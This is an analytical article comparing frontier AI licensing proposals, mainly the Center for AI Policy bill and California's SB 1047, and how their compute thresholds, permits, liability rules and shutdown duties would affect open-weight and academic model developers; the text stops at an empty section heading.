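# How frontier AI licensing proposals treat open-weight models and academic developers

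## Licences, thresholds and open weights

Frontier AI licensing would require developers to get official permission before they build or release the most capable AI models. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of AI rules by a Washington think tank. Few governments have since required licences, and most of the rules that became law oblige developers to publish safety plans or report accidents. Licensing proposals mainly concern large companies that train a model and keep it on their own servers. They are a poor fit for developers who publish their models for anyone to download, and for the universities and nonprofit laboratories that train models for research.

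Suppose a laboratory trains a language model and publishes its weights. Someone in another country downloads them and trains the model a little further on his own data, which removes its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. A small hosting company sells access to the altered model, and a customer uses it to break into a hospital's computers. Who should have needed permission, for which step, and who is responsible for the damage?

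What someone is permitted to do and who pays afterwards are separate questions, and a law can address one without the other. Courts can assign liability even where no licence exists.

### What counts as a licence

A licence is official permission that someone must have before taking an action such as training a model, offering it to the public, publishing it, sending it abroad, or buying the chips to train it on. One way to recognise a licence requirement is that the developer has to wait if the authority never replies.

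Registration usually requires a developer to tell an authority that a model exists and who made it, without waiting for approval. If the authority can reject the registration and offering an unregistered model is illegal, registration is effectively a licence. Reporting duties require a developer to hand over information, such as test results or news of an accident. Under California's S.B. 53, for example, a developer typically has 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury.

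Safety-plan duties require a developer to write down which severe harms its model might cause, how it will test for them and what it will do about them, and to publish the plan, often with parts redacted. CSIS found some version of this in all nine frameworks it compared, which included six US state bills, the European Union's code of practice and a set of voluntary company commitments. A developer with an adequate plan can release its model without asking for permission. The plan can still stop a release if the developer has promised not to publish a model that fails certain tests, but the developer itself decides whether the model has failed.

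The difference between requiring permission before release and imposing a duty on the developer matters a great deal for a model whose weights are published, because a regulator who objects after release cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. It may matter less for a model on a company's own servers, which the regulator can order the company to switch off.

### Weights, and what "open" covers

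A language model's weights are the long list of numbers that encode what it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, define an open-weight model as one whose weights the public can download and freely modify. The usual modification is fine-tuning, which is further training, normally with far less computation than the original run. A fine-tuned model is a derivative, a term that also covers unmodified copies and other altered versions. Someone who modifies or builds on another party's model is a downstream developer.

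"Open-source" is a stronger claim. In software it means that anyone may use, study, change and share the program, and in science it also implies public data and methods. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, has published a definition for AI that keeps to both standards. Özcan and colleagues point out that many models companies advertise as open fall short of it because the companies withhold the training data or the full code. Laws that favour "open-source" models define the term in their own ways, so a model can qualify under one law but not another.

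For questions of control, the weights matter most. The stranger in the example needed neither the training data nor the original code.

The word "licence" causes confusion because it also refers to the private terms that developers attach to their downloads, which involve no government permission. These terms are hard to enforce. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

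### What a developer gives up by publishing

When a developer serves a model through its own website or programming interface, customers exchange text with the model, and the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can monitor requests for signs of abuse, refuse some of them and close accounts. If somebody finds a way round the safeguards, the developer can retrain the model or add a filter, and every customer gets the repaired version at once. In an emergency, it can withdraw the model. Users still get round safeguards, however. Thieves can also steal the weights, which is why nearly all the frameworks in the CSIS comparison require developers to protect them.

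Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses this control over every copy that others hold. It cannot see what people do with the model on their own machines. A patch helps only those who choose to install it, and deleting the official download leaves existing copies in circulation. A downstream developer can fine-tune the safeguards away at little cost. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training through small, harmless-looking changes, and standard tests often missed the damage.

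Open-weight developers can reduce risk mainly before release, through measures such as testing, building in safeguards and warning downstream users about known risks. The EU's code of practice steers them towards these measures because monitoring after release is so difficult.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, observe that a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, while a drug rarely becomes riskier because of anything its maker does after it leaves the factory. They liken widely used AI systems to the bank's products, since keeping such systems safe takes continuous monitoring. An open-weight model fits neither case, because its developer loses control of it at release, as a drugmaker does, but users can then modify it. Once the weights are published, the developer can no longer carry out continuing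 duties, so a rule that relies on them must either take effect before publication or fall on someone else, such as the hosting company.

Whether loss of control makes a release harmful depends on the model and on the marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models, search engines and other tools already allow. Researchers dispute how large that risk is. In July 2025 Hugging Face, the main public repository, held more than 200,000 text-generation models, and some of the ten most downloaded were about 400 times the size of others. Nobody proposes to license all of them, so a licensing law needs a trigger, meaning a fact that decides who or what the law covers.

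### Companies, models or chips

Under an entity-based rule, coverage depends on the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that would cover any person or organisation that spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the list of models, and that legislators can follow spending more easily than training methods. They also argue that some risks, such as a failure to vet staff or to guard a valuable algorithm against theft, have little to do with any particular model.

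This wording would exempt a typical university laboratory, whatever it trained, but would cover a giant firm even if it published only small models. It would also exempt the stranger and the hosting company, unless they were spending on the scale of a frontier developer.

California's S.B. 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, was a model-based rule. It would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and at least $100 million of computing to train. The bill would have imposed duties without requiring a licence, but a licensing law could use the same trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that no finding in the technical literature ties 10^26 operations to catastrophic potential. The number was a rough proxy for "the next generation" of models, and it soon became outdated. Shortly before the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many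 frontier models at mathematics and coding and almost certainly fell below the threshold. Such models perform better partly because they compute for longer when they answer a question, and a count of training operations does not include that computation.

Compute-based licensing requires a permit for the chips, data centres or computing time needed for training. US export licences for advanced chips are an existing example, since the seller must hold the licence before shipping. A domestic version might bar data centres from renting out enough computing time for a very large training run unless the customer could show a permit. S.B. 1047 had a milder requirement that operators of computing clusters know their customers. The bill's threshold of 10^26 operations is a model-based trigger because the duties it triggers attach to the model, although such a threshold is often called a compute threshold.

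Controls on chips apply to the laboratory in the example before it has trained anything. They don't directly affect whether the laboratory then publishes the weights, and they probably wouldn't affect the stranger, who needs very little computing power.

Legislators can also combine triggers. S.B. 53, California's successor to the vetoed bill, pairs the 10^26 threshold with an annual revenue threshold of $500 million.

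### Counting the operations

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on a computer. The thresholds refer to the total number of FLOPs in a training run. Both CSIS and Ball and Ramakrishnan expand the abbreviation as operations "per second", but that measures a chip's speed, and a threshold of 10^26 per second would make no sense as a description of a model.

A standard estimate for language models is:

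training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are, for this purpose, the weights. Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. To process one token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more. So a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training text needs about 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. (Some models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and for those only the active fraction counts.)

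The estimate works best for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. When lawmakers first adopted thresholds, that stage accounted for roughly 99 percent of training compute. By mid-2025 industry observers put the later stages at 10 to 20 percent, and many expected the share to grow. Ball and Ramakrishnan list some of the questions a legal definition would now have to settle, including whether to count the computation that generates artificial training data, a run that crashes and restarts from an earlier point, or an experimental technique that turns out to add nothing. Lawmakers could settle these questions, but two states could do so differently, and a developer near the threshold has an incentive to prefer the answer that keeps it below.

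### Three thresholds and their price

Three compute thresholds recur in the laws. In the EU, a developer whose model reaches 10^23 FLOP must have technical documentation and a copyright policy. At 10^25 FLOP, the developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report incidents and secure it against theft. The European AI Office can also place individual smaller models in this tier. The American threshold is 10^26 FLOP, which most of the state bills took from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

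A threshold of 10^26 is a thousand times higher than one of 10^23. A model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^25 after training on about 17 trillion tokens. A model trained on the same text would need a trillion parameters to reach 10^26. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26 and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Those figures are probably minimums, because developers often don't disclose how much compute they used and outsiders have to estimate it.

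Estimating the cost of a given number of operations requires a chip speed and a price. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, is rated at just under 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. In a real run, chips spend much of their time waiting for data or other chips, so 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip is a reasonable assumption. At that speed, 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 chips.

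At $2 a chip-hour, a common round figure, the bill is about $140 million. Market prices in 2026 were mostly higher. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, lists the H100 at $2.82, which brings the total to $196 million. 정 (2026), in the Korean news article *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported that the H100's price on another index, from the trading platform Ornn, rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September.

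| Training compute | H100 chip-hours | Cost at $2.00 | Cost at $2.82 | Cost at $3.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 69,000 | $139,000 | $196,000 | $228,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | $13.9 million | $19.6 million | $22.8 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | $139 million | $196 million | $228 million |

These prices fluctuate: SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40 percent rise in H100 rents in spring 2026, but by late November The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. The cost also depends on the chip. Nvidia's B200 is a little over twice as fast as the H100, so at the same efficiency 10^26 FLOP takes about 31 million chip-hours. That costs $114 million at the SemiAnalysis index price of $3.68 an hour, or $208 million at Ornn's September price of $6.75.

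The fall in training costs is clearer over a longer period. In the second half of 2023, the SemiAnalysis index put the H100 at $6.62 an hour, at which a 10^26-operation run would have cost about $460 million. The legal threshold has stayed the same since then, while the cost of reaching it has more than halved. Critics of S.B. 1047 expected this and feared that the bill would come to cover far more than frontier models, so its drafters added the $100 million condition.

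All of these figures cover only chip rental for one successful training run. They leave out salaries, data, failed attempts and earlier experiments, which can add a lot to the total. The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model reportedly cost $6 million, but the computing that led up to it seems to have cost much more.

Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or 29 chip-hours, which costs $82 at $2.82 per chip-hour. S.B. 1047 had a separate tier for fine-tuned models that started at $10 million.

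## The first licensing proposals and the Center for AI Policy bill

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a US Senate subcommittee that the government license powerful AI models. A group of researchers published a licensing proposal in July, and two senators published another in September. All three proposals were outlines that said little about models a developer wanted to publish. In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, drafted a complete bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, which had to address such models.

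### What the 2023 proposals covered

SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Altman proposed a "combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above a certain level of sophistication, with internal and external testing before release. This left open whether an authority could stop a release, since registration alone would not allow it. He was more definite when senators questioned him, recommending a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. He said a threshold based on training compute would be easiest, but he preferred one based on what a model can do.

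Altman said that he did not want to stop open-source developers, individual researchers or start-ups from working on less capable models. According to GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023), he wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train and deploy the largest language models, including his own. Under this scheme, a university would be exempt from licensing only while its models stayed below the capability threshold. Altman did not explain how a developer above that threshold might get permission to publish weights.

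Markus Anderljung and colleagues from AI companies, universities and think tanks examined that problem further in *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023). They proposed safety standards for highly capable models that could endanger the public, registration and reporting requirements, and ways to enforce compliance. One enforcement option was to require a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly to develop one. They called open-sourcing an important public good but thought it might be prudent to hold back frontier models with potentially dangerous capabilities until developers could show that release was safe. Their focus on frontier models excluded nearly everything that academics and small companies were training at the time.

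Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published their framework in September. It is about a page long and is archived by AGORA as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. An independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models (the framework's example is GPT-4) or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Licensed companies would have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report harmful incidents. The framework contains no exemption for universities and no rule for open weights, although the two senators had written to Meta in June to complain about the spread of its LLaMA model. Its reference to "companies" might leave universities out, but the outline is too brief to be sure.

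Some advocacy groups wanted much lower thresholds. The blogger 1a3orn collected examples in a January 2024 essay. The Center for AI Safety (not the Center for AI Policy) had suggested special rules for any system that took about 10^23 FLOP to train, had 80 billion parameters or scored above 70 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In 1a3orn's reading, these rules would have effectively banned the release of Llama 2, Meta's already published open-weight model. The Future Society, a think tank, wanted providers of models above a similar threshold to be able to withdraw them after deployment, which open-weight developers cannot do.

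The campaign group PauseAI suggested requiring approval to train models above a certain size, such as 1 billion parameters. Training a model of that size on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, which costs roughly $235 in H100 time at $2.82 an hour. A graduate student could afford that, so such a rule would have brought ordinary academic work under licensing.

### The bill's four tiers

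When the Center for AI Policy launched in 2023, it called for a federal authority to license frontier AI development and for strict liability for severe harms, meaning liability without proof of carelessness. Its 2024 bill would have created that authority, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. In *RTFB* (2024), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who broadly supports this kind of regulation, went through the bill section by section, quoting its main definitions and criticising many of the details.

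The bill would have sorted AI systems into four tiers:

| Tier | Systems covered at first | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Low-concern | Less than 10^24 FLOP in the final training run | None |
| Medium-concern | At least 10^24 FLOP, unless a higher tier applies | Register the training plan in advance and test monthly; stop training and report if the model scores 80 percent on any listed benchmark |
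| High-concern | A capability that could pose major security risks, or capabilities at or very near the frontier | Obtain permits |
| Extremely high-concern | The agency would write a definition within 12 months | Meet further deployment requirements, which the agency would set within 30 months |

Only the top two tiers involve a licence. A medium-concern developer has to file a plan and keep testing, but Mowshowitz does not mention any need to wait for approval.

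By the formula for training compute, training a 70-billion-parameter model on about 2.4 trillion tokens takes 10^24 FLOP. That much compute costs about $2 million at $2.82 per H100-hour. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, was trained on 2 trillion tokens using 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and would have been low-concern. Falcon 180B, an open-weight model from the United Arab Emirates, used about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and would have been at least medium-concern. So would the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which Meta released nine days after the bill came out.

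The April bill was a retreat from the Center's earlier positions. Its first proposal would have put Llama 2 under a regulator, according to 1a3orn. In a later interview, the Center set the threshold for its "high risk" category at 3 × 10^24 FLOP or 85 percent on MMLU, and said models in that category could not be open-sourced. Falcon 180B exceeded the compute threshold. The April bill had no such ban and defined its high-concern tier by capabilities.

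The second half of that definition matters most for open-weight developers. A model close to the frontier is high-concern, and so needs a permit, even if nobody has found a dangerous capability in it. As the frontier advances, an open model could in principle become stronger every year without needing a permit, as long as it stays far enough behind the best models.

### Permits for chips, training, weights and deployment

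A high-concern system would need separate permits for the hardware, the training run, possession of the weights, and deployment. Each permit would be narrow. The hardware permit would cover one collection of chips, and the training permit would cover one planned system with the features listed in the application. The deployment permit would cover the final version of a model and a specified set of users, and a substantial change to the model or the set of users would require a new application.

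If the laboratory in the earlier example published a high-concern model, it would need all four permits, and its deployment application would have to name the whole public as the users. The stranger who altered the model would also need a permit, because the bill would make using or improving a frontier model without one a misdemeanour, with six months to a year in jail, and Mowshowitz interprets this as covering fine-tuning. The hosting company would presumably have to apply as well, since it would be deploying a substantially changed model to new users.

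Downloading is a harder problem because the permit rules, read literally, would require everyone who downloads a high-concern model to get a permit first. Each permit to possess weights would cover only one set, and regulators would judge applicants partly on whether they limit access to people with the proper permits. A developer could still share weights with a list of approved laboratories, but this would be much more restrictive than open release.

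The rule for medium-concern derivatives is less clear, because the definition that Mowshowitz quotes can be read two ways. The 10^24 threshold applies to the "final training run", and fine-tuning normally takes far less compute than that. If the fine-tuning counts as the final run, a derivative of a medium-concern model drops into the lowest tier. If the original training counts too, every hobbyist who fine-tunes such a model has to register a plan and run monthly tests.

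### How openness would count in an application

A randomly chosen panel of three officials, whom the bill calls AI Judges, would score each application with help from technical evaluators, normally within 60 days. An applicant could appeal to a board and then to the courts. The bill lists what the panel should consider but sets no passing score.

For deployment, the panel would look for evidence that the model is "robustly aligned", meaning that it behaves as intended under plausible conditions. It would also ask for plans to trace the model, keep it out of countries without adequate AI safety laws, stop later changes such as fine-tuning from making it more dangerous, monitor it, and shut it down if necessary. The other considerations concern the model's own dangers, such as whether it could help with bioweapons or spread by itself.

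Mowshowitz counts eight considerations and argues that an open-weight model fails five of them outright, namely alignment and all four of these plans. He concludes that publishing the weights of a high-concern model should simply be illegal under such a law.

The bill does not go that far. Under a separate subsection on open-source systems, regulators must weigh risks and benefits fairly. The subsection cites the risk that an open system "might be difficult or impossible to remove from the market" if it turned out to be dangerous, and the benefit of "voluntary, collaborative, and transparent development". It also forbids automatic determinations, so a panel could not reject an application merely because the weights would be public. Mowshowitz finds this incoherent because he can't see how a panel could apply the deployment criteria honestly and still approve publication.

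He is probably right about most cases. The subsection would give an open-weight developer a hearing without changing the criteria, and a panel that wanted to refuse would have plenty of grounds. But a sympathetic panel might approve a model that was high-concern only because it was close to the frontier, if tests had found nothing dangerous in it. The outcome could therefore depend on which panel heard the application.

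A public argument over the bill concerned the same ambiguity. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, wrote in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* that open-source projects would have to verify and track all their users and ensure that each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". In *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, the Center's director, Green-Lowe, called this false and pointed out that open-source projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to apply the rules fairly. Neither point addresses the claim about tracking. The criteria for a weights permit include knowing the real identities of one's customers. This criterion applies only to high-concern systems, and it counts towards a score, so Chilson overstates it by saying that projects would have to comply. But a project that ignored it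 would weaken its application.

### Liability for later modifications

The bill's liability rules would apply alongside the permits. They combine a duty of care with strict liability, subject to an exception for genuine errors, and allow punitive damages. Private victims could sue. Liability would be joint and several, so a victim could collect the full amount from any one responsible party, leaving the parties to divide the cost among themselves.

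In the example, the hospital would probably have trouble finding the stranger, and the hosting company might have little money, so the obvious defendant would be the laboratory that trained the original model. The bill explicitly rules out open-source release as a defence, and a developer could not argue that misalignment was unforeseeable. Mowshowitz describes no provision that either ends the original developer's liability after someone else modifies the model or makes the developer liable for every derivative, so a court would still have to decide whether the laboratory was responsible for what the stranger did. California's S.B. 1047 dealt with modified copies more directly.

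An open-weight developer can't cut off abusive users, so it would have to account for this risk before release, perhaps through insurance, which the agency could require as a condition of a permit. A university or volunteer project would find this difficult even if it paid no fees.

### Academic and small developers

The low-concern tier would be the main protection for universities, because few of them could spend $2 million on a single training run. Above that tier, the bill would offer no general academic exemption, but it would make applications faster, waive fees for research and open-source applicants, and give small businesses some unspecified support.

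Some developers could also file a fast-track form of less than two pages, meant for specialised systems. The bill's examples include self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting, search engines and image generators. Chilson had complained that the new agency would govern even weather forecasting, and Green-Lowe replied that the bill explicitly exempted such models. The fast track largely supports Green-Lowe's reply, although a developer might still have to file the form.

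The form would help an academic climate group much more than one studying general-purpose language models. Mowshowitz doubts that intended use is the right test, because the underlying model's capabilities are what matter. He suspects that the drafters mainly wanted to exempt small fine-tuning jobs, such as adapting a large model to recommend products.

The scoring would also work against newcomers. Panels would consider an applicant's resources, abilities, reputation and record of forecasting what its models will be able to do. These criteria are sensible for a company that wants to train a dangerous system, but they would put a young nonprofit laboratory with little money and no record behind OpenAI or Google, however careful its plan was.

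### The objection that licensing concentrates power

In July 2023, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made the best-known case against licensing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, a response to the paper by Anderljung and colleagues. He argues that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe against every misuse, so a regulator who insists on safety will end up keeping the full model from the public. Ordinary people would get a restricted service, while the company's staff would keep the unrestricted version. Criminals and hostile states could train their own models or obtain existing ones through theft, bribery or blackmail. Howard fears that the groups with full access could become more powerful than any state, and notes that large differences in power have historically led to violence and subjugation. He favors open-source development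 instead, so that more people can study the technology and defend themselves with it.

A possible reply in Altman's testimony is that training a frontier model costs so much that only a few companies can do it, with or without licences, so a rule confined to those companies takes nothing away from anyone else. This works reasonably well for permission to train but not for permission to publish, because publication gives full access to people who could never afford to train such a model themselves. A licensing law that exempted every small developer could still produce the concentration Howard describes by stopping one large company from releasing its weights.

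Whether that would be a bad result depends on how dangerous the models are. If a published model would mostly help people write software and find security holes in their own systems, withholding it would deny them large benefits and add little protection. If it would let a small group make a pandemic pathogen, wide access would make defense much harder, because a single attacker could do enormous damage before anyone responded. Howard assumes that defenders gain at least as much from access as attackers do. Mowshowitz assumes the opposite about high-concern models, and he concedes that anyone who sees little catastrophic risk in future systems should oppose every version of the bill.

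The bill's text gives a good deal of support to Howard's side of the argument about concentration. Mowshowitz himself worries that the discretion over reputation could lock out newcomers or let an administration punish a company it dislikes. The drafters tried to limit capture by industry. Senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years, and they could not lobby for three years after leaving. These rules would make it harder for OpenAI to control the regulator, but they would not help a university compete with OpenAI for a permit.

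The Center's main reply was that the bill targets only the most advanced and dangerous systems. That was largely correct in April 2024. The great majority of open models were far below 10^24 FLOP, and even the larger ones would mostly have faced registration and monthly tests. Three months later, Meta released a 405-billion-parameter Llama model that took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train and performed nearly as well as the best closed models. That model would very likely have needed permits.

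The tiers could also become stricter. The agency would review the adequacy of the high-concern thresholds every year, but Mowshowitz points out that it would not have to consider whether they were still necessary. Chilson describes a one-way ratchet that would make rules hard to loosen. Courts could set aside a stricter definition only on clear and convincing evidence that doing so would pose no major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its powers. An open-weight developer could therefore rely on the bill's leniency only until the agency's next review.

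### The 2025 version

No member of Congress had sponsored the bill when Chilson wrote about it. In April 2025, the Center for AI Policy (2025) released a new version, the Responsible AI Act, that exempted developers who spend less than $1 billion on training. At $2.82 a chip-hour, $1 billion pays for about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. No university trains models at close to that scale, so the exemption would protect academic developers far more securely than the fee waivers and fast-track forms of 2024.

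It would do less for open releases by the largest companies. A developer above the threshold would need a deployment permit, and before getting one it would need an independent auditor to certify that its safeguards were adequate to prevent catastrophic outcomes. That would be hard to certify for an open-weight model, because users can remove its safeguards.

Nine days after the Center released the new version, Altman testified in the Senate for the first time since calling for licences. The hearing was about competition with China. According to Fortune (2025), he stressed that ill-considered regulation should not slow American AI.

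## California's SB 1047 and duties that follow a model's copies

Unlike the Center for AI Policy's draft, California's S.B. 1047 had a legislative sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced it in February 2024. Both houses had passed it by the end of August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill would have required developers of very large models to plan for catastrophic harms, test for them and take reasonable care to prevent them. Some of these duties extended to copies of a model held by other people, and much of the argument about open weights concerned those copies.

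### Why critics treated it as a licence

The first version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) required a developer to decide before training whether it could rule out "hazardous capabilities", such as the ability to help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. A developer that could rule them out had to certify this, under penalty of perjury, to a new state Frontier Model Division, and was then exempt from most of the other duties. A developer that couldn't rule them out could still train the model if it adopted safeguards and certified its compliance every year.

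The Division would have collected these certificates without approving them, and developers could proceed without a reply, so this was not a licence. But CalChamber (2024), the newsletter of the California Chamber of Commerce, objected to a mandatory safety finding before training, criminal penalties and a new regulatory body with an ill-defined role. To a developer, that combination could look much like licensing. The Chamber also argued that the rule would stop companies from training frontier models altogether, because they would have to test a model before it existed. This argument overstated the rule's effect, since the bill gave developers who could not make the finding another way to proceed.

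A later draft came closer to a real licence. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the bill and the committee's own amendments in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which denied that the bill created "a state-sponsored licensing regime". But from 2028, those amendments would have required a developer to get a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. A private firm could therefore have held up a release by not issuing the certificate.

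The final text replaced the certificate with annual audits. The developer also had to send the state's Attorney General a statement of compliance no later than 30 days after release. In an August letter, four professors who supported the bill emphasised that companies would not need a government agency's permission to train or deploy a model (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*). This was true of the final text. It prohibited a release that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but the developer made the first judgment and the Attorney General could challenge it in court.

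### The thresholds in the final text

As sent to Governor Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new covered model if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Whoever did the extra training became the new model's developer and took on the bill's duties for developers. From 2027, a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but only the legislature could change the dollar thresholds, except for inflation adjustments.

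Wiener cited the $10 million threshold as a concession to open-source developers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). The concession was smaller than it sounds, because a fine-tuner became the responsible developer only if it met both the $10 million and the 3 × 10^25-operation thresholds. At $2.82 per H100-hour, that many operations cost about $59 million. A company could therefore spend $20 million retraining a published model and leave the original laboratory as the responsible developer.

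Below that point, the bill treated most copies as "covered model derivatives", including unmodified copies, copies combined with other software and copies with changes other than fine-tuning. The June draft also included any copy fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, and the law firm Foley & Lardner summarised it that way. The final version added a requirement that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded a cheaply fine-tuned copy, although the term still included an untouched copy and one fine-tuned for $20 million.

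This was almost certainly a drafting mistake. The drafters seem to have added the $10 million condition to two definitions when it belonged in only one. Even a specialist blog, Inside Global Tech by the law firm Covington & Burling, reversed the clause by describing fine-tuned derivatives as copies that took *at least* 3 × 10^25 operations. A court might have corrected the mistake, since the bill required courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes.

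The Assembly committee had a more basic worry about the fine-tuning threshold. It doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against anything others might do with almost a third of the original computation. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's guidance that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. On those figures, behaviour starts to change with one token of fine-tuning for every 65 million in the original training.

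### The shutdown dispute

The February text required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of any model they had not certified as safe. This meant stopping the model and every copy and derivative on all computers "within custody, control, or possession of a person". The text didn't specify which person. On a broad reading, a developer had to be able to switch off every downloaded copy, so it could not have published the weights of such a model.

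A spring amendment was meant to exempt models that developers shared under standard public terms, but the Chamber of Commerce complained, with some justification, that the wording was very hard to interpret. The Assembly committee then limited the shutdown duty for derivatives to those "controlled by a developer". It explained that a developer could build the kill switch into the hardware that trained or ran the model, and that people who downloaded a model would not find "an immutable kill switch" inside it. The final text applied the same limit to the original model.

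The objection continued after the bill was amended. On 6 August Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, published the best-known academic attack on the bill, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (Li, 2024), which argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if someone could delete it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the requirement no longer applied to open models outside the original developer's control. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made the same point in an article that Wiener's office helped to place. Bengio (2024), in *Yoshua Bengio*, added that the drafters had designed the exception so that open-source developers could comply.

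Marcus and Bengio were right on this point. The remaining shutdown powers applied to the developer's own copies and to very large computing clusters, whose operators had to be able to cut off customers using enough computing power to train a covered model. Neither applied to a student running a downloaded model on a university machine.

### Reasonable care for copies out of reach

The bill's duties on shutdown, cybersecurity and reporting incidents within 72 hours applied only to copies the developer controlled. That limit didn't apply to the duty to "take reasonable care" to stop a covered model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling a critical harm. A critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or autonomous conduct by a model; or something comparably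 grave.

The developer therefore had to consider what others might do with their copies before it released a model. Its safety plan had to explain how it tested for the effects of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. A developer that tested its model only with refusals intact, when anyone could remove them by fine-tuning, would have had trouble showing reasonable care.

Reasonable care is a familiar standard in negligence law, and a developer can meet it without preventing a disaster. Earlier drafts required "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk, which sounded more like a promise about the outcome. Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* describes the August change from assurance to care as one of several concessions to industry.

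The final text told courts to consider the quality of a developer's safety plan, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how it compared with the plans of developers of similarly powerful models. The last comparison could hurt an open-weight developer, because a closed competitor can monitor users and close accounts. Chilson, who had also attacked the Center for AI Policy's bill, raised a different objection. He argued that developers would copy each other's precautions to protect themselves in court, and that new approaches to safety would become legally risky.

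The bill also eased the burden on open releases by excluding harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, a form of marginal-risk test. Information from another covered model didn't count as available elsewhere. But the bill voided any contract term that shifted liability under it to users in return for access, so a laboratory could not have shifted that liability to downloaders by publishing a notice with its weights.

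| | First version, February 2024 | Final version, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million |
| Fine-tuning that transferred responsibility | None | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million |
| Copies subject to shutdown | All copies held by "a person" | Copies the developer controls |
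| Filing | Certification to a new state division, under penalty of perjury | Statement to the Attorney General, with no perjury clause |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | 10 percent of development cost, excluding labour | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, and only after harm or an imminent threat |

The shutdown change removed the most serious obstacle to publishing weights. The new fine-tuning threshold helped less, because it relieved the original developer of its duties only when someone else did a very large amount of further training. Under the final bill, a nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve the state's regulations, with one seat reserved for a member of the open-source community and two for academics.

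### A $1 million modification under both texts

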